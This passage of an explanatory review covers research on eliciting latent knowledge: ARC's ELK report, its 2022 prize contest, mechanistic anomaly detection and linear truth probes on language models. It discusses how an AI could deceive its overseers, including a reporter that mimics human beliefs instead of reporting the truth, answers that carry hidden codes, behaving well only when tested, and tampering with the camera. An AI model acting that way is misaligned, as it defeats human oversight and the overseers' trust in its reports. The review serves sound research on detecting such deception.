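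Even a perfect solution to the narrow problem would leave some manipulation unreported. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain nudge him to say "7" when someone asks him for a random number. Christiano, Cotra and Xu would accept "chance" as the reporter's explanation, because people have no richer account of such choices. The reporter would also miss an advertisement that slowly changes what its viewer wants by means the viewer can't recognise. Their plan for handling that kind of manipulation is only tentative, and it does not rely on the reporter to reveal it.

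### Getting better labels

The human simulator ties with the direct translator because the labels come from people who saw only the actions and the footage. A trusted person could break the tie by operating the vault, trying to fool the people watching, and then supplying the labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will therefore contradict the operator's label.

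The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough person, who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels wherever the direct translator does. But suppose the vault's AI later corrupts the camera's memory through a quirk of transistors that no human knows about. The reporter will say that the diamond is safe, because the person it imitates would find nothing wrong.

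The builder can respond by teaching people more. Several proposals would use AI assistants to extend human understanding, such as debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. People could then stage thefts that use the quirk of transistors and label them correctly.

The breaker replies that human science may need too much computation. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, found the predictor's knowledge directly. Human science, even when AI speeds it up, moves by hypotheses and experiments that people can follow, and it may not reach the same knowledge with a similar amount of computation. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a system that could also explain why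 each protein folds as it does. The report looks for a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor, because developers might otherwise skip it. Under that limit, people may never learn what the predictor knows.

A more radical suggestion is to skip the science and have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. Imitative generalization follows this idea by searching for the change to the human model that would let people make the best predictions. Ideally, the search would add the facts about transistors and leave the concepts of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best model has no such concepts, and a person who adopts it can predict every pixel of the footage without being able to say whether there is a diamond in the room.

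The report calls this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of things in terms of which someone describes the world. The standard illustration has people thinking in solid objects and the AI in atoms, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu are more worried about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and no human language describes them well. (The same possibility would hinder a search for a model's hidden aims.)

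The report compares the situation to receiving the source code of the universe from the aliens who run it as a simulation. Working out the rules in that code through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code and a screen showing what each step produces, people might match it to everyday objects much faster, and a correct match might be obvious once someone found it. The report's goal is more demanding, because it requires a procedure by which people could recognise the correct match for any model they might receive.

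Interpretability runs into the same difficulty. If a single neuron records whether the diamond is there, a researcher can find it by inspection about as easily as by training a reporter. If the concept is spread across the network in a pattern more complicated than the predictor itself, many interpretations will seem to fit, and the researcher could invent the structure they were looking for. To choose between interpretations, they would need the same kinds of rules that Christiano, Cotra and Xu tried to supply for reporters. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty the mismatch accounts for, and mention both 50% and 5%. Much of the rest may come from predictors that contain their own learning or planning processes, each with its own hidden knowledge.

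### Penalising the human simulator

In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone would not solve the problem, and that a method probably has to examine how the reporter works as well as what it answers. The 2021 report tries five penalties based on how the reporter works.

A direct translator can be simpler than a human simulator, because it only needs to specify where the predictor represents each human concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translation can grow with the predictor until it is more complex than the model of human reasoning, whose size is fixed.

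The report makes this precise using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In its example, people living in the grid see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They recognise objects, such as "D", which has a size of 5 and moves diagonally, by their effect on this count. The predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator must store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator needs only the rules for how objects move and change into one another, which grow more slowly in length. If the objects are large enough, the penalty favours the human simulator.

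A penalty on computation time could favor the direct translator, which can reuse work the predictor has already done, over the human simulator, which has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. The breaker imagines a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables in which almost every answer depends on a great many of them, so translation is slow. The breaker adds that the human reasoning may be quick on the questions in the training set. Some reasoning, such as recovering a message from well-encrypted text, is prohibitively slow for anyone, but probably neither reporter could answer a question that required it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu leave it partly open whether the penalty works, because a clever choice of questions might still make honest translation faster. They saw more hope in this approach than in any earlier attempt.

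Another penalty applies to reporters that use variables the predictor computes late, and should favour honesty. The predictor computes the footage last. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears an hour later. A direct translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator needs the predicted footage of the tear, because people's beliefs will depend on it.

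However, what people will believe is sometimes settled before what will happen. Suppose the thief fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and plans to steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. People are then certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A bad reporter could stop as soon as it finds proof either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would often be faster than the direct translator, but it would give the wrong answer in this case.

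The direct translator is also specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language. It might decide whether the diamond is present by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless for any other predictor. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many predictors, and the builder can penalise it for that. A human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. It must then store a description of the expected predictor, but this adds little to its length if the predictor is vast but simple to describe, as a simulation of atoms obeying a few physical laws would be. The authors still thought the idea had significant promise where the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they take to be the usual situation.

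The last penalty is for inconsistencies across many scenes. Suppose a harmless-looking action, $X$, is the first step in corrupting the camera. After $X$, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence of the diamond 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't understand $X$, and give each outcome 1%.

When the human simulator predicts footage of a safe diamond, it reasons as people would and assigns equal probability to tampering and a successful defence. Across all scenes with $X$, it therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage, whereas independent reports would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, and it reports both about 0.5%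 of the time, as independence predicts. The negative correlation between the human simulator's reports therefore distinguishes it from the direct translator.

A bad reporter could learn to remove such correlations by searching for places where they are likely and adjusting its answers. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where people are mistaken, which would be slow to get from an enormous predictor. The breaker supposes that a medium-sized model could reveal the same mistakes with little computation.

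Christiano, Cotra and Xu say that this argument is far from conclusive. They compare the penalty to a result in computer science about provers who can't communicate with each other. Two such provers have to give a checker consistent answers without knowing what the other has been asked, which lets the checker verify far more than it could with one prover. Honesty might similarly be the easiest policy for a reporter that has to stay consistent across an enormous number of possible scenes.

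They were most excited about asking why a reporter is consistent, though this idea was vaguer. A direct translator would be consistent because the predictor's model of the world is coherent, while a human simulator would be consistent because it searches for stories that people find coherent. A method that could trace the cause might distinguish the two even if their answers matched. Nobody could yet define such a "reason" mathematically.

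For a developer who needs a method immediately, the report suggests training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Even one such report matters because a human simulator would have no reason to make it, at least until someone trains the reporters to sound alarming. The report expects this method to fail for models large enough to contain learned planning processes. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists.

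### The 2022 contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to play the builder, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that survived all the counterexamples so far. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 set aside for an unfamiliar idea that was especially promising or required new thinking to break. Most submissions explored approaches that the Center had already considered.

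Proposals based on two ideas earned only honourable mentions. Some tried to reward a reporter for giving different answers about two scenes with identical footage, as a direct translator would and a human simulator would not. But a bad reporter can also do this by treating the predictor's state as a random number and using it to pick a story that fits the footage. Other proposals looked inside the reporter for signs that it was predicting human beliefs. A human simulator would pass that inspection if its workings were too scrambled for anyone to reuse for another task.

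The most common prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter if its answers help another AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. Randomly made-up answers should not help. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its answers. Even if the trainers leave it no choice of wording, it can encode information in its claims about things the footage doesn't settle, such as events on the far side of the moon. Banning irrelevant questions would not prevent this, because when tampering is suspected, the footage leaves many relevant facts unsettled, including whether any tampering took place.

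Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, a screen slides in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it moves too fast to appear in any frame. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, the direct translator's answers barely change, while the human simulator's switch from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal works if similar scenes have similar activations. But a predictor might represent the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the activations but describes a very different world.

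Some entrants restricted what the reporter could see. They penalised it for using many of the predictor's activations, or compressed the predictor's state to keep the answers but not the footage. However, predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than finding out what is true, and a compressor could simulate the human beliefs and store only those. The Center wasn't sure that such a compressor was computationally feasible, and thought this approach did make it harder for a bad reporter to work.

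Abram Demski proposed that the trainer make the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the other answers change sensibly. The breaker responds with a reporter that monitors one fixed spot in the predictor for interference. When it detects any, it treats it as a code for "suppose the diamond had gone" and answers as a person imagining that would.

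Training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors is perhaps closest to what developers would do anyway. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model that becomes honest early in training will stay honest. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that at some point acquires a second, different way of modelling the world, like one that tracks cells in the Game of Life and then starts tracking gliders. The old translation does not cover the new model, and simulating a human may be the simplest way to answer questions that depend on it. The resulting reporter would be honest about some of what the predictor knows and misleading about the rest.

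Some of these counterexamples are much more contrived than others. A predictor seems quite likely to acquire a new way of modelling the world, but it would be surprising if training produced a reporter that decodes interference as a hypothetical question. The contest's rules gave both the same weight, so the list of defeats does not show developers which methods are most worth trying.

### From reporters to explanations

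The Center's later work grew out of the question of why a reporter is consistent. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu discussed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for strange events inside a network, hoping they will warn of a sudden turn to bad behaviour. In ordinary scenes, the predictor predicts a diamond in the picture because the diamond stays where it is. When someone has hacked the camera, it predicts the same picture by a different route. A detector that could recognise the usual route could flag the departure without translating any of the predictor's concepts into human ones, which might avoid the ontology mismatch. It would provide less information than a reporter, since an unusual mechanism may be harmless, and one of the main problems Xu and Filan discussed was how to relate anomalies to bad behaviour.

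The detector needs a definition of "the usual route". Xu and colleagues had tried to lay the groundwork in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on heuristic arguments in mathematics. Such an argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians use these arguments constantly, although they prove nothing and a new consideration can overturn them. The Center hoped a similar argument could explain a network's behaviour when no proof is within reach.

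The programme also studied how to estimate the probability of rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes experiments on language models in which methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling. The team then moved to theory about much simpler networks with random weights.

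That theory now centres on the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) conjectures that, for any type of network, some "mechanistic" estimation method does at least as well, on average over random networks of that type, as running the network on random samples. A mechanistic method does not rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

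The article illustrates this with the numbers below $2^{30}$. Each number scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Someone who wants to estimate the average score checks 1,000 numbers, and their scores add up to 40. Sampling assumes the rest are like these and gives an estimate of $40/1000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimate presumes that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the 1,000 known scores provide no information about the others. It gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is wrong, the estimate may be badly wrong too. Correcting it requires an explanation of the hidden pattern, which the method then takes into account.

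Sampling relies on the wrong assumption for an AI that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so the Alignment Research Center wants an alternative. Its full plan is to record each new piece of structure as it forms in a model during training, use those records to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that estimate. The plan doesn't use a reporter or ask the model any questions, but the Center presents its current work as the most promising approach to the agenda in the 2021 report.

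The plan involves watching training because the finished weights may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. The Alignment Research Center says that if a network's weights could end up scrambled in this way, ordinary analysis of them would be hopeless in the worst case. Someone who had recorded the structure as it formed might still understand it.

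The results so far are a long way from this goal. The Center has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network, a multilayer perceptron, on random inputs more efficiently than sampling. The guarantee holds only on average over networks with random weights, and a trained model's weights are not random. According to the 2026 article, the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into better estimates. Mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

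*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of critical posts that David Matolcsi began publishing in 2025, and the discussion around it raise the further problem of how a method that looks for explanations should select what to explain. Such a method will naturally focus on whatever makes the model perform well, but a hidden plan to deceive may contribute nothing to performance during training. The method would still have to explain that plan, without wasting effort on countless other details that are irrelevant. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that it now had clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though these might not be more reassuring.

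Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. Today nobody can predict from a model's weights how often it will solve a given kind of maths problem, although anyone can find out by running it.

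Christiano puts the chance that the Center will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant at about 10%. The work may still be a valuable backup, since in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent AI under control. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

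## Probes that look for a truth signal in activations

While the Alignment Research Center worked on theory, other researchers tested very small reporters on real language models. Most of these reporters are linear probes that estimate the probability that a statement is true.

### How researchers train a probe

A researcher starts with statements that people have labelled, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Japan" (false). The model processes each statement, and the researcher records the activation at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then attention can have brought in information from the whole statement. The model's own weights don't change. If $h$ is the recorded activation, the probe calculates

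$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$.

Here $w$ is the vector of learned weights, $w \cdot h$ is the weighted total, and $b$ sets the threshold. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the researcher treats anything above 0.5 as "true".

The usual way to choose $w$ and $b$ is logistic regression. With $y_i = 1$ for a true statement and $y_i = 0$ for a false one, it minimises

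$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p(h_i)) \right]$.

A true statement given a probability of 0.4 adds about 0.9 to this sum, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

A simpler method, difference in means, averages the activations for the true statements, averages those for the false ones, and subtracts:

$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$.

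Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged $(3, 1)$ on true statements and $(1, 2)$ on false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives $w = (2, -1)$. At the midpoint of the averages, $(2, 1.5)$, $w \cdot h = 2.5$, so the researcher could set $b = -2.5$. A new statement with the activation $(2.5, 1)$ would then have a total, $w \cdot h + b$, of 1.5 and a 0.82 probability of being true. For a statement with the activation $(1.2, 1.8)$, the total would be $-1.9$ and the probability 0.13.

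Real activations have thousands of numbers. If there are fewer labelled statements than numbers, some weight vector will fit almost any set of labels, so a probe's score on its own training statements means little. Researchers therefore test probes on statements, and preferably whole topics, left out of training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another check, a control task in which researchers give words random labels and see whether a probe can learn those too. If it can, its success on the real labels may come from memorising words.

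### The first truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early truth classifier. They used a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a linear probe, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They applied it to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, trying activations from five layers between the middle and end of each model. They trained the classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth.

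Azaria and Mitchell's title overstates what this experiment could show. They supplied the statements, and a model that only processes a false one, such as "Paris is in Japan," is not lying. The classifier was therefore judging whether a piece of text was true.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that large enough models represent truth along a direction in activation space, and that difference in means, a simple linear probe, finds this direction about as well as more elaborate methods. They also changed activations along the direction and got a model to treat false statements as true. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared several kinds of probe and found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models tend to have a clearer one.

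All of these probes need labels, so they share the difficulty that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described for reporters.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe without truth labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

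For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" ($x^+$) and one that answers "No" ($x^-$). These form a contrast pair. The researcher records the model's activation for each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the final word. A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimises the average over all the questions of

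$(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-)))^2 + \min(p(x^+), p(x^-))^2$.

The part before the plus sign is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the confidence loss, which is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. Without the confidence loss, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for everything.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
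|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the researcher averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. With 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.85, or "Yes".

The loss is zero both for a probe that is always right and for one that is always wrong, so someone has to decide whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to make this choice in principle without labels, using statements joined by "and".

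The method is appealing because it needs no labels. A developer could train the probe on questions that nobody can answer, including whether an unchecked repair works, and human labeling mistakes could not mislead it. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a model other than truth would have this kind of consistency.

They tried the method on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, common-sense questions and short stories to complete. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards particular answers. The method therefore picked up some signal without labels, but logistic regression trained with labels did much better, at 83.7%.

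The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers were looking for this kind of gap between what a model knows and what it outputs, but most of the other models resisted the misleading prompts, so the result depends on one model.

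### Why consistency does not identify knowledge

Levinstein and Herrmann had pointed out that "true and commonly believed" obeys the same law of probability as "true". In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that a probe can have zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is odd, even though its answers depend only on the letter count.

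They also proved that a probe doesn't have to be this extreme. Start with any probe and any other way of sorting the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace each of the probe's probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$. The probe now sorts the questions in the new way, and its loss is the same. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which are exactly as inconsistent as before. (The confidence loss does fall, from 0.04 to 0.01, because the original formula has a slight bias towards low probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues proved the result for a version that corrects this.)

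The proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe could compute those functions from a real model's activations, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues expected training to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations, and ran experiments to see which feature that would be.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Without the extra word, probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, could tell positive reviews from negative ones. With it, their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search instead told "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

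Real data doesn't look like this, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, who judged each review positive or negative at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. They may have tracked a simulated person's belief, but the researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

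In a subtler version, the prompt implies Alice's opinion of a text instead of stating it. It shows her identifying the topics of several texts correctly, except that she always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. When a new text was about a company, almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search answered as Alice would. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. Two other methods that use no labels were still accurate here.

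Farquhar and colleagues also found that probes were more accurate on a set of questions about common misconceptions when the prompt included an instruction to take questions literally and avoid myths. They argue that a probe for knowledge should not depend on such an instruction. This evidence is less convincing than the Alice experiments, because a prompt may change what the model represents as true.

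They also applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which data varies most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. It made much the same predictions as contrast-consistent search, even though it doesn't use the consistency loss. Most of the success of contrast-consistent search therefore seems to come from using contrast pairs rather than from the consistency loss.

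The human simulator is particularly hard for this approach to rule out. People also believe that a statement and its negation can't both be true, so a model's representation of what people would conclude will usually be consistent. Burns suggested that a model would have only a few such truth-like features, and that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. More consistency rules would not obviously help, because those beliefs may satisfy them too.

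### Quirky models

Farquhar and colleagues showed what can go wrong when researchers train probes without labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues studied how far a probe trained with labels generalizes to cases where the model gives wrong answers.

Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets, each with correct labels and a plausible but mistaken rule for answering. In the addition dataset, the rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In a dataset about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the rule is to look for words such as "not" and "never". The researchers trained eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, on each dataset, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow the mistaken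 rule when Bob appeared.

They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output nearly always agree on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to track either one, but they differ on Bob's. If the probe still gives the correct answer on Bob's prompts, the model must represent that answer while writing something else.

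Mallen and colleagues measured each probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then worked out how much of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's the probe recovered:

$\text{gap recovered} = \dfrac{\text{AUC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}$.

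The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to the developer's situation, in which people can label only simple repairs but want to know about difficult ones. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice.

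Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe performed nearly as well as it did at its best layer. A developer could apply this rule too, since it needs only examples with trusted labels.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions. The method was meant to train on all the data, including questions that nobody can label, but it recovered only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it that way. Its probes did have the advantage of rarely switching to copying the model's output on Bob's prompts.

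Mallen and colleagues also tested a simple version of mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center's idea of flagging unusual internal processes. They recorded the probe readings from every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far new readings fell from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. The detector did worse on the datasets where the two names made little difference to the model's answers, which suggests that it responded partly to how the model was answering and not just to the name.

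These results are the most encouraging evidence that probes can recover what a model knows when its output is wrong, but the setting was favourable. Training made only a small adjustment to the weights of most of the models. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with the small adjustment. Nothing in the training rewarded the models for hiding the correct answer, and every model was also trained to give that answer whenever Alice's name appeared.

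### When a probe beats the model's own answer

A probe is worth using only if it gives the developer information they couldn't get more easily from the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) compared probes with reading the output.

Researchers gave small models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, even on logical structures that the probe had not been trained on.

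The model's output scores carried information about the correct answers, even though it looks as though the model knew them and failed to give them. Before a model picks a word, it computes a score for every word it could write next. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "NO" from the score for "YES", and this margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The model always scored "YES" higher, but usually by less when the conclusion was invalid. When they required a larger margin before counting an answer as "YES", accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

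The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger models, from 0.076 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. So in these tests, most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already in the output scores.

Some of the probe's signal also came from something other than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, probably because many of the wrong conclusions sounded less plausible. To rule this out, they built a maze task in which the model had to determine whether an ant had ended up at a given position, so the statement alone contained no clue to the answer. On long paths, both the probe (0.58) and the margin (0.54) detected little. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59, a larger advantage for the probe than in any of the logic tests.

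In another test, models wrote out conclusions in their own words. A simple predictor using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, matched or beat the probes at predicting whether the answer was correct. Some earlier claims that models know more than they show may come from tests without this comparison.

Villuri and colleagues make a good case that researchers should report these simpler baselines, but they tested only models that had no incentive to conceal anything and had at most 8 billion weights. A quirky model is trained to give wrong answers when Bob's name appears in the prompt, and this training pushes the output scores themselves towards the mistaken rule. Moving the threshold would therefore probably not recover the truth, but a probe on a middle layer might.

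### Information that the model does not use

An accurate probe shows only that a fact can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that fact, and use was one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. If a probe detects information the model doesn't use, its readings could stay accurate throughout testing and then stop matching the model's behaviour in a new situation.

Researchers test for use by changing the activations. One method removes the probe's direction:

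$h' = h - \dfrac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$.

After this change, $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every statement, so the probe gives the same reading for all of them. If the model relied on that direction, its answers should change.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, removing a direction gave very different results depending on how the researchers had chosen it. They used 25 prompts on which the model represented the true answer but did not give it. When they removed the direction a linear probe used to detect falsehood, the true answer came back in none of the 25 cases. When they removed a direction associated with the false word, it came back in 11. So it was possible to change the model's answers, but the probe had not found the direction that mattered. (It worked best about a third of the way through the network, well before the layers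 where the researchers intervened.)

When removing information doesn't change a model's behaviour, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. The model may not use the information, it may hold a second copy elsewhere, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied the last possibility using people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answers. If a probe's direction doesn't change them, the probe must have found the wrong one. According to the paper's subtitle, probes without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) favour "intervention-unfaithful" features, which predict the fact but can't be used to control the answer.

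Researchers can also insert a belief and see whether the model acts on it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues did this with models that recommend flights in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026). Over five rounds, a model sees which of three flights a user prefers and has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal reasoner, which updates probabilities correctly but sometimes guesses wrong. Another was trained on the user's actual choices.

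Linear probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from both versions, though more accurately from the one trained on the ideal reasoner. Tsvilodub and colleagues then took typical activations from cases where the user had a strong preference, such as for low prices, and mixed them into the activations in new cases. They scored the models on whether their recommendations changed when the inserted belief called for a change and stayed the same when it didn't. A model unaffected by the inserted belief would score about 0.5.

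The version trained on the ideal reasoner scored 0.77, and the other scored 0.52. Inserting a random vector of the same size barely changed the recommendations, so the effect did not come from just disturbing the model. In the upper layers, a probe could still decode the belief, but inserting a different belief there no longer had any effect.

They also fed the decoded beliefs into an explicit formula for choosing flights. For the version trained on users' choices, the formula's choices matched the ideal reasoner's 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own choices. The model therefore didn't use all the information about the user in its activations that could have improved its recommendations. For the other version the difference was small, 86% compared with 84%.

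Both versions started from the same model and did the same task, so a probe may read a belief that the model acts on after one kind of training but that has little effect on its behavior after another. A developer who retrains a model would have to test again whether the model acts on the belief, as well as whether the probe is accurate.

### A scholar from 1500

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (November 2026), Ghosh tested whether truth probes read something that models rely on when they answer in character. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%. The probes' readings also shifted towards "true" on these statements.

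Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the model's answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods a model accepted from 5% to 65%, it would still raise it by at least 52 points with the truth directions removed. If the persona changed answers by changing what the model represents as true, removing these directions would be expected to undo most of the effect.

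Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The persona seems to change the probe's reading and the answer by largely separate routes. A researcher who saw only the correlation would probably have concluded that the probe had found the belief behind the answer.

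Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the models might store the same truth information in a form that survives the removal. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using such a probe as a lie detector, because a good match between the probe's readings and the model's answers doesn't show that the answers depend on what the probe reads.

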